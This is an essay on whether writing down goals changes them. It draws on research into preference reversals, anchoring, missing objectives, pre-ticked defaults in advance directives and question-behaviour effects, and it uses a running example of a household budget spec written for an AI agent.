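# Does requiring people to write down their goals first change the goals they hold?

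## What it means for a written goal to match what someone wants

Many procedures require people to write down what they want before anyone acts on it. Patients fill in forms about medical care they may need years later. People who use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software, often describe the work in writing before the agent starts. An elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to state what they want, such as a question, a form or an interview. People naturally assume that it records a want the person already had. Psychologists and economists have argued for more than fifty years about how often that is true, mostly using evidence from choices with much lower stakes than medical care.

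Suppose Ruth wants an AI agent to build an app for her household budget. Before the agent begins, she has to fill in a specification, or spec, which is a written statement of what the work should achieve and how to tell whether it has. For months she has been annoyed that she can't tell how much money is left for groceries in the last week of the month, so she writes that the opening screen must show that figure. This is an example of *capture*, because the written goal matches one she held before anyone asked.

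A later field on the form is for what each user can see. Ruth has never thought about this, but she thinks that she and her husband should have an equal say over the family's money and that neither should have to account for every coffee. She writes that both of them can see all the totals but not each other's small purchases. This is *completion*. Ruth had a partial goal, and writing it down led her to settle the rest in a way that fits the other things she cares about.

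The last field is for a monthly savings target, with "10% of income" as a sample answer. Ruth writes 10%. If the sample had been 5%, she would have written 5%, and on a form with a field for things the family would like to spend more on, she might have set no target. All three forms are equally reasonable ways of asking. This is called *manufacture*, which means that the content of the written goal comes from the procedure.

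Ruth cannot reliably tell completion from manufacture by how the writing felt, because the difference depends on what she would have written under a different procedure, and she only ever goes through one. If another sensible form had included a field for how the couple would deal with a payment that one of them did not recognise, she might have thought about fraud instead of coffee and written, just as sincerely, that both of them see everything. If she would have, her rule about small purchases was manufacture too, even though she reasoned her way to it from things she cares about. Manufacture need not be bad for her, and she may be glad of the savings target. The term also describes only the written goal, so Ruth may now want to save 10% or may merely have filled in a box.

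The stakes are much higher in an advance directive, a document stating what medical care a person wants if they later cannot decide. A healthy person may have to say whether they would want a feeding tube in a condition they have never experienced. The form itself can also affect the answer, as researchers have found by ticking one of the boxes in advance. By the time a doctor reads the answer, the person can no longer correct it.

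In spec-first work, someone writes and approves the specification before an AI agent begins, sometimes with an AI model drafting the text. Ruth has one advantage over the patient, since she can open the finished app and change the spec if she dislikes it. But even a small app involves dozens of decisions that she has never had a reason to make.

### Preference reversals

A constructed preference is one that a person works out while someone is asking, rather than retrieves from memory. The idea owes a great deal to an experiment on gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets and had them pick the one they would rather play. One pair was:

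- a safe bet, with a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94 per play. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets again, one at a time. This time they imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

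Across six such pairs, the students picked the safe bet in 51% of their choices. In five out of six of those cases, they then put a higher price on the long shot. For 127 of the 173 students, this happened every time they had picked a safe bet. They rated their preferences as strongly when they reversed as when they were consistent, so they were not picking at random for lack of a real preference. Carelessness does not explain the reversals either. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that careless answers in these data would have produced the opposite reversal (picking the long shot, then pricing the safe bet higher) about equally often. The opposite reversal made up 3% of responses, against 42% for the one they had predicted.

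Suppose a student chooses a safe bet over a long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. This is a problem for theories of rational choice. If her prices are accurate, each bet is as good to her as its price in cash, so preferring the safe bet implies that she would rather have $3.80 than $6, which is absurd. Either her preferences are circular, or her prices and choices do not measure the same thing. The second possibility is a failure of procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same preference.

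In his 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes how he, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman separated the two explanations. They had people choose between each bet and a sum of cash between the two prices. If the student above takes $5 over the long shot, which she has just priced at $6, her price was too high by the standard of her own choices. Only 10% of reversals were circular. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, mostly because people overpriced the long shot.

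Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people overprice the bet because they start from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and usually don't lower it enough to account for the odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting figure. A further experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The relative size of the prizes correlated with people's prices (.55) but not with their choices (−.03), while differences in the possible loss correlated with their choices (.82) but not with their prices. One participant said that his view of a bet's worth changed when he saw it alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something." Someone who fills in a form one field at a time likewise judges each entry largely on its own.

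The effect has been hard to get rid of. It persisted when 14 students played the bets for real money after long instructions and repeated chances to reconsider. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it again among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then set out to discredit the finding with a design that dealt with thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals remained. The effect also appears outside gambling. In another study that Slovic reviews, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer and also put a cash value on each, and 41% chose the air but gave the computer the higher value.

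### Constructed, discovered or inherent

None of this establishes what people had in mind before they were asked. *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a reprint of a chapter that Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein wrote in 1980, describes researchers as taking it on faith that people have reasonably well-defined opinions which careful questioning can bring out. Slovic's 1995 review rejects that assumption for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He argues that people have no master list of preferences to consult in these cases, so they build a preference on the spot, for instance by anchoring on a number or choosing whichever option is better on the most important feature. He does not conclude that asking is pointless, and quotes a proposal he made earlier with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein that people who design surveys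 of value should work as architects of a defensible answer, not as archaeologists uncovering one. On that view, the form's role in producing Ruth's spec is a problem only if the form was bad.

Fischhoff (1991) describes a range of positions on how fully formed people's views are. At one end, people have a ready answer to any question. At the other, they have only a few basic values, such as health or fairness, and must work out each specific answer from those. In between, they have firm views about parts of a question and none about the rest. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, add that people move along this range as they gain experience. A first-time parent buying a pushchair does not know whether a heavy one will be sturdy or awkward, but by the second child the parent knows that light is better and how much it matters.

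After failing to make the reversals disappear, Plott defended a version of the older assumption, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, summarises it as the view that each person has coherent preferences, but an unfamiliar task can hide them. On this view, with enough practice and enough at stake, people arrive at considered choices that reflect those preferences. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, explain that anomalies in surveys would then be errors in what people state and would not threaten the standard theory of what they prefer.

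Some evidence supports Plott's hypothesis. Two teams eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But Sugden and his colleagues tested the hypothesis and found that other violations of the standard theory often survived repeated, paid experience. The successful experiments also may not show that traders discovered preferences they already had, because a trader who loses money whenever her answers conflict will learn to make them agree either way. Braga and Starmer distinguish learning how an institution works from learning one's own values, and a market could teach the first without the second. Even if Plott is right about experienced traders, his hypothesis gives little reassurance about advance directives, which most people write once, without the repeated feedback that traders get.

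Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher, argued in 2008 that his field overemphasized the construction of preferences. He said its experiments used odd tasks designed to produce the effect and neglected inherent preferences, which are stable dispositions people have before anyone tests them. His example was a pillow he liked at once. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift largely agree in *The Synthesis of Preference*. Their example is a child who has never eaten chocolate but prefers it to broccoli at the first taste, because the child already liked sweet things. In their account, the disposition is fairly stable, and the situation turns it into a preference for a particular thing. They concede that it is currently hard to test whether the disposition or the situation drove a given choice. Simonson may have had a dormant taste for that kind of pillow, or something about the shop may have made him like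 it. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, makes the fair point that constructed preferences can still be stable, and calls the notion of an inherent preference unclear.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "constructed." In *Values and preferences*, Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2010) point out that it can mean that a preference changes with the context, or that a person calculates it while deciding. They argue that every preference is constructed in the first sense, since context influences nearly every part of judgment. How much a person calculates a preference depends on their goals, mental limits and experience.

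Ruth certainly worked out her rule about small purchases on the spot. Under their distinction, this is completion if she would have reached much the same rule on any reasonable form, and manufacture if the rule depended on the particular form she was given. So evidence that people work out their answers while writing doesn't show that the procedure supplied them. The rival theories also look less opposed when applied to one document. The grocery figure is the sort of ready-made want that Plott and Simonson have in mind, and the savings target behaves as Slovic would expect. Fischhoff's range seems the best starting point, and each line of a spec or directive has to be placed on it case by case.

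### Four tests

It is hard to tell whether Ruth's written goal matches what she wanted before she saw the form, because nobody can observe that directly. Her earlier complaints about groceries are some evidence, but asking her now is another elicitation, with the same problem as the form. The remaining tests are whether the written goal stays the same when the form changes, whether it lasts, whether the person endorses it after learning how it was elicited, and whether it guides what they later do.

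One test is to change the form, as the gambling experiments did, and see whether the answer changes. If Ruth's savings target follows the sample figure, the sample supplied the number. This is the most direct test of whether the form created the goal, but a changed answer is evidence only about the options compared. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately paired bets of nearly equal value, and the students regarded all of them as worth playing, so at least one preference, for playing over not playing, was never in doubt. Ruth may likewise have no view between 5% and 10% and still be certain that she does not want to go into debt. An unchanged answer isn't conclusive either, since two forms can share a bias, and someone who remembers their first answer may simply repeat it. When researchers give different forms to different groups, they can tell that the form affected answers, but not which people's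 answers it affected.

Most importantly, what people write can change without a change in what they want. The student who prices the long shot at $6 and then takes $5 for it does not act on the price she wrote down. (Slovic adds that this does not prove that her choice shows her true preference and only the price is wrong.) Similarly, Ruth might leave a ticked box ticked without ever forming a wish about it. The form would then have changed the spec but not what she wants. Showing that a procedure changed the person requires evidence from outside the document.

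A goal can last without having captured what the person wanted, though one that is gone by the next morning probably reflected little that they wanted. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who had picked a safe bet over a long shot three times out of three, but had also priced the long shot higher three times out of three. His choices and his prices were each stable over the session, yet they contradicted each other. Procedures can even produce stability. Hoeffler and Ariely paid 84 students to listen to unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and the payment attached, a subject on which presumably none of them had prior tastes. Preferences settled fastest among those who had begun by making hard choices between the noises. So a goal that Ruth still holds in a year may be one that the form gave her and that has since become stable. Nor does abandoning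 a goal show that it never matched what she wanted. If her rent goes up and she drops the savings target, she may have meant it when she wrote it.

One can test endorsement by showing people how their answer came about and letting them keep or reject it. After the real-money experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the interviewer walked them through a "money pump", a series of trades that each fit their stated values but left them poorer after every round. Two refused to change anything. The student in the published interview lost 149 points in the money pump and agreed that his answers did not fit together, but he still could not say which was wrong. He said he would not be happier playing the long shot, and that lowering its price would be "just to make myself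 look rational."

Kahneman thought that people can often do better than this. In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman recalled asking people whether they would buy a theatre ticket if they had lost one they already had, or if they had lost the same sum in cash. Those who began with the lost ticket often switched from not buying to buying after considering the lost cash, while those who began with the cash still chose to buy. He took this as a sign that people recognise one of the answers as more their own, though he called the observation informal. With other problems, such as a choice between health programmes described in lives saved or in lives lost, he found that people were dumbfounded and had no sense that either answer was the real one.

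Sugden doubts how far this holds, because people's judgment of which answer is really theirs may itself shift with the context. It may also shift with pressure from an interviewer. And a person's endorsement of a goal is better evidence of whether to respect it than of where it came from. Ruth could learn that her 10% was only the sample figure, decide that it is a good one, and keep it, even though the goal was originally manufactured.

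Conduct can mislead about whether a written goal matches what someone wants, though it seems like the strongest evidence because acting takes effort. If Ruth ignores every savings reminder and then deletes the feature, the target probably never meant much to her. But people also fail to do things they sincerely want to do. Kahneman gave the example of people who don't save but feel that their true self wants to. People may also act on a goal because it is written down. If the app warns Ruth every time she nears her limit, she may well spend less, as she would have under a limit that came from the template. With an advance directive, the patient can no longer choose, so the conduct is that of doctors and relatives. Care that matches the document shows that they followed it, but not whether the patient wanted that care.

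## How the form changes what people write

Forms differ in the blanks they provide, the order of their options, and whether they include a sample number or a box already ticked. Researchers have varied these features while asking about the same thing, then compared the answers. Some experiments used wine and unpleasant noises, but two used real advance directives and seriously ill patients.

### Blanks

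A form can change what people write just by including or omitting a space for it. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how much people leave out when they start from an empty page. They asked MBA students to imagine choosing a business school again and to list every objective that mattered to them. The students then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as geographic location and the availability of electives. They ticked the ones that mattered and marked which of those they had already written down, even if in different words.

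The 62 students who completed the task had written 7.4 objectives on average, but they ticked 13.6, and 7.6 of those were new. The missing objectives were often important. Seven in ten students had left out at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and one in ten had left out their top one. In a second study, 70 executive MBA students did their ranking a week later, when they were less likely to remember which objectives they had thought of themselves. Of these students, 35% had left out their top objective.

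To test whether these students were careless because they had already chosen a school, Bond and his colleagues studied 28 students who were still looking for a summer internship. This group had a week to think, a reminder halfway through, and encouragement to consult other people. On average, they still left out 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the objectives they had left out 6.8 on average and the ones they had written down 7.4.

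The master list might have given the students some of these objectives. To check that the students were paying attention, the researchers added an invented objective, mentoring other employees, to the final ratings. It scored only 2.9, and the students had left about half of the master list unticked, so they did not endorse everything they saw. This evidence is not conclusive, because few interns would expect to mentor anyone, and a more plausible invention might have scored higher. A student who ticked "is enjoyable to do" presumably wanted an enjoyable summer before reading that line. It is harder to tell whether students already held the objective "allows me to meet interesting people" or adopted it because it sounded like a good thing to want.

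So the absence of something from a document is weak evidence that its author doesn't care about it. Ruth's spec may omit what happens to her records if she loses her phone, though she would call this essential if asked.

In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked students why they had missed so many of their own objectives when choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about half said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough. In further experiments, people wrote longer lists when they had category names to organize their objectives under, or when the researchers warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to add more. The extra objectives were no worse than the others. Giving people sample objectives helped less.

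Category names help because people tend to stay within one kind of objective and have trouble moving to another. A form with well-chosen headings can bring out wants that people would leave off an empty page. But headings also direct attention to what the form's designer chose. Portugal's official advance directive, reproduced in *Portuguese Advance Directives*, words its boxes on resuscitation, artificial organ support and artificial feeding as refusals, so a patient going down the list is thinking about what to refuse.

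### Starting numbers

Ruth copied her savings target from a sample answer. The best-known evidence that an arbitrary number can influence what people write comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). In that study, 55 MBA students saw six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. They first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they wrote down the most they would pay. Both answers could lead to a real purchase, which gave the students a reason to be honest.

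Students with social security numbers in the upper half offered between 57% and 107% more than those in the lower half, depending on the product. The fifth of students with the lowest numbers offered an average of $16 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the highest offered $56. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and nearly all of them valued the better wine above the lesser one. Ariely and his colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness. A person's first valuation is partly arbitrary, but later ones are consistent with it, so together they seem to reflect settled preferences.

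Their other experiments used an annoying noise, which has no market price and which people could hear before putting a price on it. Some participants first considered being paid 10 cents to hear it again, and others 50 cents. The first group then asked for 40 cents on average to listen again, and the second for 60. The gap did not close over nine rounds, although both groups asked for more when the noise was longer. When the experiment used auctions, bids within each auction moved closer together, but the groups that had started from a high number stayed far above those that had started from a low one.

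In another of the experiments, people's social security numbers again affected how much money they wanted for hearing the noise. But the numbers had no detectable effect on whether people ranked the noise as more or less annoying than missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The numbers apparently changed the price people wrote down without changing how much they disliked the noise.

Later researchers have often found much weaker anchoring. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis re-examined the 2003 result with common market goods and found "very weak anchoring effects" (quoted by Jason Collins in *Replicating anchoring effects*). For *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (2020), Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof gave each of 316 people a bottle of wine and had them roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. The participants said whether they would sell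 at that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. The fifth with the highest rolls asked for only 7% more than the fifth with the lowest, a difference that could easily be chance. In the 2003 experiment, the top fifth had offered two to three times as much as the bottom fifth.

The wider literature is mixed too. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), a meta-analysis of 53 studies, describes strong and consistent early results followed by weaker and less consistent ones. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports that starting numbers reliably affect people's answers in classic tasks, such as guessing an unknown quantity, but that studies disagree about their effect on preferences.

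The threefold gap for the keyboard is therefore probably not typical. The die is also a poor model of a form. People who rolled it knew that the number was random, whereas Ruth could reasonably assume that whoever wrote "10% of income" thought it a sensible target. If she did, she was taking advice, and an experiment with dice is weak evidence of how often people do that. The ordering seems more robust in the 2003 results. Ruth's view that groceries matter more than savings is more likely to be her own than the 10% figure is, though preference reversals show that even an ordering can depend on how someone asks.

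### Pre-ticked boxes in real advance directives

A default option is the choice that stands if the person does nothing. *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of defaults on outpatients in Philadelphia who were at least fifty, had an incurable chest disease such as lung cancer, and had no advance directive yet. Of 313 eligible patients, 132 agreed to take part.

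The researchers randomly gave each patient one of three directives. On all three, patients recorded an overall goal of care, which could be to extend life or to minimize pain and suffering, and then their preferences about five treatments, such as a feeding tube. One form already had an X beside the comfort goal and beside refusing each treatment. Another had an X beside extending life and receiving each treatment. The third had no marks. Patients with a marked form learned how to cross out an X and choose something else. The researchers encouraged all patients to involve relatives and doctors.

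Among patients who returned a directive, 77% chose comfort on the comfort-default form, 61% on the neutral form and 43% on the life-extension form. The marks also affected choices about particular treatments. In the same order, 54%, 45% and 26% refused a feeding tube, and 42%, 32% and 20% refused cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Answers about intensive care, ventilators and dialysis differed in the same direction, but those differences were not statistically significant.

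Because the forms were assigned at random, the groups should have started with much the same mix of views. If we assume that nobody rejects a default because it is the default, we can estimate how many people's answers depended on which option was already marked. The 43% who chose comfort when life extension was marked would also have chosen it on the comfort form. The 23% who did not choose comfort when it was marked, some of whom may have chosen no overall goal, would not have chosen it on the life-extension form either. The remaining 34% would write down comfort as their goal only on the form that had it marked.

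The neutral form produced 18 percentage points more comfort choices than the life-extension form, so slightly over half of the patients who follow the default seem to lean towards comfort when they have to choose for themselves. If some patients choose against the default on principle, they offset some of the followers in the totals, so the true share of followers is above 34%.

This estimate comes from a small sample. The published percentages correspond to 20 of 26 patients on the comfort form, 20 of 33 on the neutral form and 15 of 35 on the life-extension form. The 95% confidence interval for the share of followers is roughly 11% to 57%.

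Halpern, Small and colleagues (2020) repeated the test in *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days*, with 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics in two Pennsylvania health systems. About three quarters of the patients had cancer, and 264 returned a legally valid directive. On the comfort form, 54 of 85 patients (63.5%) chose comfort, compared with 45 of 91 (49.5%) on the neutral form and 33 of 88 (37.5%) on the life-extension form. By the same calculation, 37.5% would choose comfort on both marked forms, 36.5% would choose it on neither, and 26% would follow the form. The interval for the followers is roughly 12% to 40%, narrower than in the earlier test.

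These estimates leave out patients who did not return the form, nearly half of those in the 2020 trial. The groups were alike when the researchers handed out the forms, but the patients who returned them may have differed between groups. Someone who disliked seeing comfort already marked might not have returned the form, instead of crossing out the X and sending it back. With so many forms missing, differences in who returned them could in principle account for the whole difference in the results.

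The usual safeguard is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. Here, that means counting an unreturned form as not choosing comfort. The table shows how much this shrinks the estimates.

| Trial and patients counted | Comfort-default form | Life-extension form | Follow the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, returned forms | 77% | 43% | 34% |
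| 2013, intention-to-treat | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| 2020, returned forms | 63.5% | 37.5% | 26% |
| 2020, intention-to-treat | 33.9% | 22.0% | 12% |

The effect of the pre-ticked box falls from 26 points among the 54% of patients who returned a form to 12 points among all patients, mostly because patients who returned nothing could not follow the tick. That alone would reduce the effect to about 14 points, even if the ticks had no influence on who returned a form. Halpern and colleagues argue that the intention-to-treat figures are heavily biased towards finding no effect, because every missing patient is counted as having decided against comfort. They are right if the question is what those patients would have written. But 12 in 100 is the better estimate of how many more of a hospital's patients would have a comfort directive on file because of a pre-ticked box.

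A study in China found a similar result, which missing forms cannot explain. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, surveyed 183 hospital patients with advanced cancer in Shandong province, and 179 finished. 66% of patients chose life extension when the form had it already marked, compared with 33% when the form had comfort marked. This difference again implies that about a third of patients follow the form. Comfort was much less popular than in the American trials. Only 33% chose it when it was already marked, and 16% chose it on a neutral form that listed it first. However, the patients knew their answers would not affect their treatment, so they had less reason to change a mark they disagreed with.

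The Chinese survey also tested the order of the options separately from the mark. In the 2013 trial, the marked option always came first, so its position might have contributed to the effect. Many ordinary forms also put one choice first. Halpern and his colleagues point out that Five Wishes, a widely used American directive, lists life support first in all three of its clinical scenarios. Ye and her colleagues gave two groups unmarked forms that differed only in order. When life extension came first, 37% chose it, compared with 58% when comfort came first, the opposite of what one would expect if people favoured the top option. With 43 patients in each group, this difference may be due to chance. Order did seem to matter for the two questions about palliative care, which more patients accepted when it came first.

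On the comfort-default form, 30% of the Chinese patients wrote that their family must follow their decision, compared with 6% on the life-extension form. These percentages represent only 13 and 3 patients, and people who chose comfort were generally more likely to want their choice followed. Still, a pre-ticked box may affect how binding people want a document to be, as well as what they put in it.

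### Whether patients lack deep preferences

Halpern and colleagues conclude from the 2013 trial that many people this ill have no deeply held preferences about care near death. Ye and her colleagues go further and conclude that their patients had no deep preferences about treatment. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation above, in which the mark made no difference to the written goal of about two thirds of the patients in the 2013 trial and three quarters of those in the 2020 trial who returned a form.

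In the 2013 trial, 21 of the 61 patients given a form with a goal already marked, or about a third, rejected that goal. They included 15 of the 35 patients with the life-extension form and 6 of the 26 with the comfort form. The paper reports that 54 of 94 patients departed from the default, but that total seems to include all 33 patients with the neutral form, treating no choice as that form's default.

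Patients also changed individual choices on the forms. The comfort form came with refusal of CPR already marked, but only 42% of patients who received it ended up refusing CPR, even though 77% kept comfort as their goal. Some may have misunderstood what CPR involves, but they were not simply accepting every choice marked for them.

People who follow the form may still care strongly about their goals. Suppose a man with lung cancer badly wants to live until his daughter's wedding and is terrified of dying on a ventilator. He may find the two goals so evenly matched that an X in one box is enough to decide his choice. He has strong preferences about both time and suffering, but only a weak preference between the two boxes. The trials can't distinguish him from someone who had never thought about the question. Resisting an X also doesn't show that someone would keep the same preference after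 a doctor's recommendation or a bad week in hospital.

In the trial reported in *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, researchers encouraged some seriously ill hospital patients to deliberate about treatment in four scenarios and made others answer intuitively. The two groups made similar choices. This is some evidence that the patients already had preferences, because extra thought might have changed their answers if they were forming them on the spot. The evidence isn't strong, since deliberation can change people's answers in opposite directions and leave the group's average the same.

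It seems safest to conclude that a substantial minority of patients have no firm preference between the goals as the form words them. For those patients, the form creates the goal they write down. Most of the others chose the same goal on either form, which is what we would expect if the form recorded goals they already held, but does not prove that it did.

### Endorsement or indifference

The 2013 trial directly tested whether patients endorsed the choices they had made. After each patient returned a directive, an investigator telephoned, explained what defaults were and how the other forms differed, read the patient's choices back, and asked whether the patient wanted to change anything. Only two of the 95 patients reconsidered, and neither changed a choice about care. One sent in a new directive that changed only the person he had appointed to make decisions for him, and the other never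 sent one.

The researchers take this as a sign that patients were content with the guidance. If a third of the 61 patients with marked forms followed the mark, about 20 people kept their answer after hearing that the form might have influenced them. If many of them had felt misled, at least one or two would probably have objected.

But the telephone call also had a default, because the existing directive stood unless the patient completed another form and had it signed by two witnesses or a notary. Patients who endorsed their choice would leave it alone, but so would those who didn't mind either way, and perhaps some who were mildly unhappy with it. Two months later, patients in all three groups rated their satisfaction with their care planning above 4.5 out of 5, but someone can be pleased to have finished the paperwork without being attached to a particular answer. A better test would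 explain the default and then have patients fill in a new neutral form, so that keeping the old answer took as much effort as changing it.

An experiment with healthy people offers some support for indifference as the explanation. Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) assigned 1,706 participants to play either a patient or the patient's spouse. The patients completed a directive with or without comfort as the default, and the spouses saw the result and learned whether it had defaults. Both then imagined that the patient would die without life-sustaining treatment but had a reason to live longer, such as the birth of a granddaughter. The defaults roughly doubled the odds that a patient chose comfort on paper. When people revisited the decision, though, they had less confidence in choices made on a default form and were more likely to override them, and the effect of the default disappeared.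 The increase in overriding was limited to choices that agreed with the default.

This fits the idea that defaults mostly sway people who are close to undecided. The design also favoured overriding the default, because the imagined granddaughter gave participants a reason to drop comfort care and they had no comparable reason to keep it. People playing a role also have less at stake than a patient with lung disease. So the experiment makes indifference a more plausible explanation for the patients' silence in the 2013 trial, but does not establish it.

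The most surprising result of the 2020 trial by Halpern, Small and colleagues was that the defaults changed what patients wrote but not what happened to them. Cloughesy and his colleagues suggest that overriding could explain this. Over a median follow-up of 18 months, the typical patient had 554 days alive and out of hospital with the comfort form, 486 with the neutral form and 550 with the life-extension form. The researchers designed the trial to rule out a harmful reduction in these days, and it did. They also found no differences in quality of life, place of death, hospital admissions or the cost of inpatient care.

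The lack of a clinical difference has a simpler explanation, which doesn't require anyone to have overridden a directive. The choice between the two marked forms changed the recorded goal of only about 12 in 100 patients, and a directive matters only once a patient can no longer decide. Even if doctors had followed every directive exactly, the average outcomes might have barely moved. The lack of a difference is therefore weak evidence about whether the patients meant what they wrote.

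### Signed directives and what their signatories said

The trials compare one form with another, so they can show that a form influenced an answer but not whether the answer was right for the person who signed it. *To what extent are the wishes of a signatory reflected* (Nauck, Becker and colleagues, 2014) addressed this more directly by comparing directives with interviews. The researchers recruited 53 people in Germany, aged 55 to 70, who had completed a directive at least three months earlier. Of these, 20 were healthy, 17 had a chronic illness and 16 were receiving palliative care. Interviewers asked what each person wanted at the end of life and, after most questions, whether the directive covered it. The researchers then checked the directive.

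They found specific contradictions or omissions in the directives of 28 people, just over half. Some examples:

- A participant wanted effective pain control "no matter what happens," but the directive refused any kind of treatment.
- A woman wanted to die in a hospice or palliative care unit. Her directive gave her home as the preferred place.
- A participant would refuse further treatment after losing both legs or becoming paraplegic. The directive covered permanent unconsciousness and brain damage but neither of these.
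- A participant named two sons as the people who would make decisions. The document named a husband who had died three years earlier.

Standard forms probably contributed. Only two of the 53 people had written a directive entirely in their own words. Most had used a form with tick-boxes or pieced together parts of several, and one had combined three complete forms that contradicted one another. Many directives asked for pain relief, but usually only once the patient was dying. It seems more likely that people had adopted a standard clause about the dying phase without noticing the restriction than that so many had independently wanted to wait until then.

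Nauck and his colleagues accept that the forms cannot have caused every problem in the directives. At least one directive still named a dead husband as decision-maker, which no form required. Eight people had used a form from a lawyer or notary, and those forms consisted entirely of standard passages that anyone could download for free. Only two people had consulted a doctor. No directive dealt with an illness its writer already had, even when the writer believed it did.

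The interviews are also an imperfect standard, since they are another way of eliciting people's wishes. The directives were more than three years old on average, so some wishes may have changed since. To guard against this, the researchers asked people whether they had put each wish in writing. When someone says yes but the document differs, a change of mind is a less likely explanation, although the person may have forgotten what they wrote. The sample was small and mostly volunteers, so the share of just over half is not a reliable estimate for directives in general.

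Nauck and his colleagues recommend giving people more space to write in their own words. Scott Halpern, who led the two American trials, has also called for approaches that "more holistically incorporate patients' goals and values," as *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* reports. But space alone may not help much, because many of the German forms already had free-text fields that people hardly used. Those who did use them mostly wrote phrases such as "I want to die with dignity." A doctor would still have to guess whether that rules out a feeding tube. The experiments on missing objectives suggest that people need specific prompts and someone to tell them that their list is incomplete. Rereading did not solve the problem either, since most participants said they had read their directive carefully before the interview, but they still missed mismatches that took no medical knowledge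 to spot.

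## What putting a goal into words does to it

Even a form with no sample answers or pre-ticked boxes makes people consider a question, often justify their answer, and find words for something that may have been vague. They might not otherwise have done these things, and any of them could change the goal before anyone files the form. Psychologists have run experiments on the effects of being asked and of giving reasons. The most developed accounts of the choice of words come from philosophers, and these accounts bear on whether completion is possible at all.

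### Being asked

Asking people whether they intend to do something can change how many of them do it. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. In *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?*, Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993) found that people were more likely to buy a product if researchers had asked them once whether they intended to. Asking repeatedly made people with little intention of buying even less likely to buy. Both effects were weaker among people who already had experience with the product.

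The question seems more likely to have made people act on a leaning they already had than to have simply given them the idea of buying, since repeating it put reluctant people off. In that case, being asked would strengthen a weak desire without determining what the person wanted.

Later reviews give different estimates of the effect, which they measure in standard deviations so that they can average studies of different behaviours. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, pooled 116 tests and found an effect of 0.24. If 50 in 100 people would do something without being asked about it, an effect of that size would raise the number to about 60. Wilding, Conner and colleagues, in *Can answering questions change health behaviours?*, found an effect of 0.14 across 96 studies.

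In a commentary on the 2016 review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) compare it with their own, which covered only health behaviour studies that assigned people to groups at random and estimated the effect at 0.09. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) added ten newer trials in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, and the estimate fell to 0.06. An effect of that size would take the 50 people in 100 to 52 or 53.

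| Review | Studies pooled | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 116 tests, randomized or not, many behaviours | 0.24 |
| Wilding and colleagues | 96 studies, any design | 0.14 |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 33 randomized studies, health | 0.09 |
| Miles and colleagues | 43 randomized studies, health | 0.06 |
| Miles and colleagues, not preregistered | 37 of the 43 | 0.09 |
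| Miles and colleagues, preregistered | 6 of the 43 | −0.02 |

The last two rows are the most worrying. Researchers who preregister a study publish their plan before they collect data, which makes it harder to bury a disappointing result or go looking for a better one. The six preregistered studies included more than half of all the participants, and on average they showed no effect. Miles and colleagues also found the lopsided pattern of results that appears when small studies with null findings stay unpublished. Rodrigues and colleagues explain why this might happen. Researchers often attach a test of the question-behaviour effect to a trial about something else, and can leave it out of the write-up if they find no effect.

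Two of the preregistered trials were large. In one, 39,538 people in the UK received a letter about bowel cancer screening, and about half also got a questionnaire about their views and intentions. The other was about organ donation and had 4,638 participants. Neither found evidence that the questions changed what people did.

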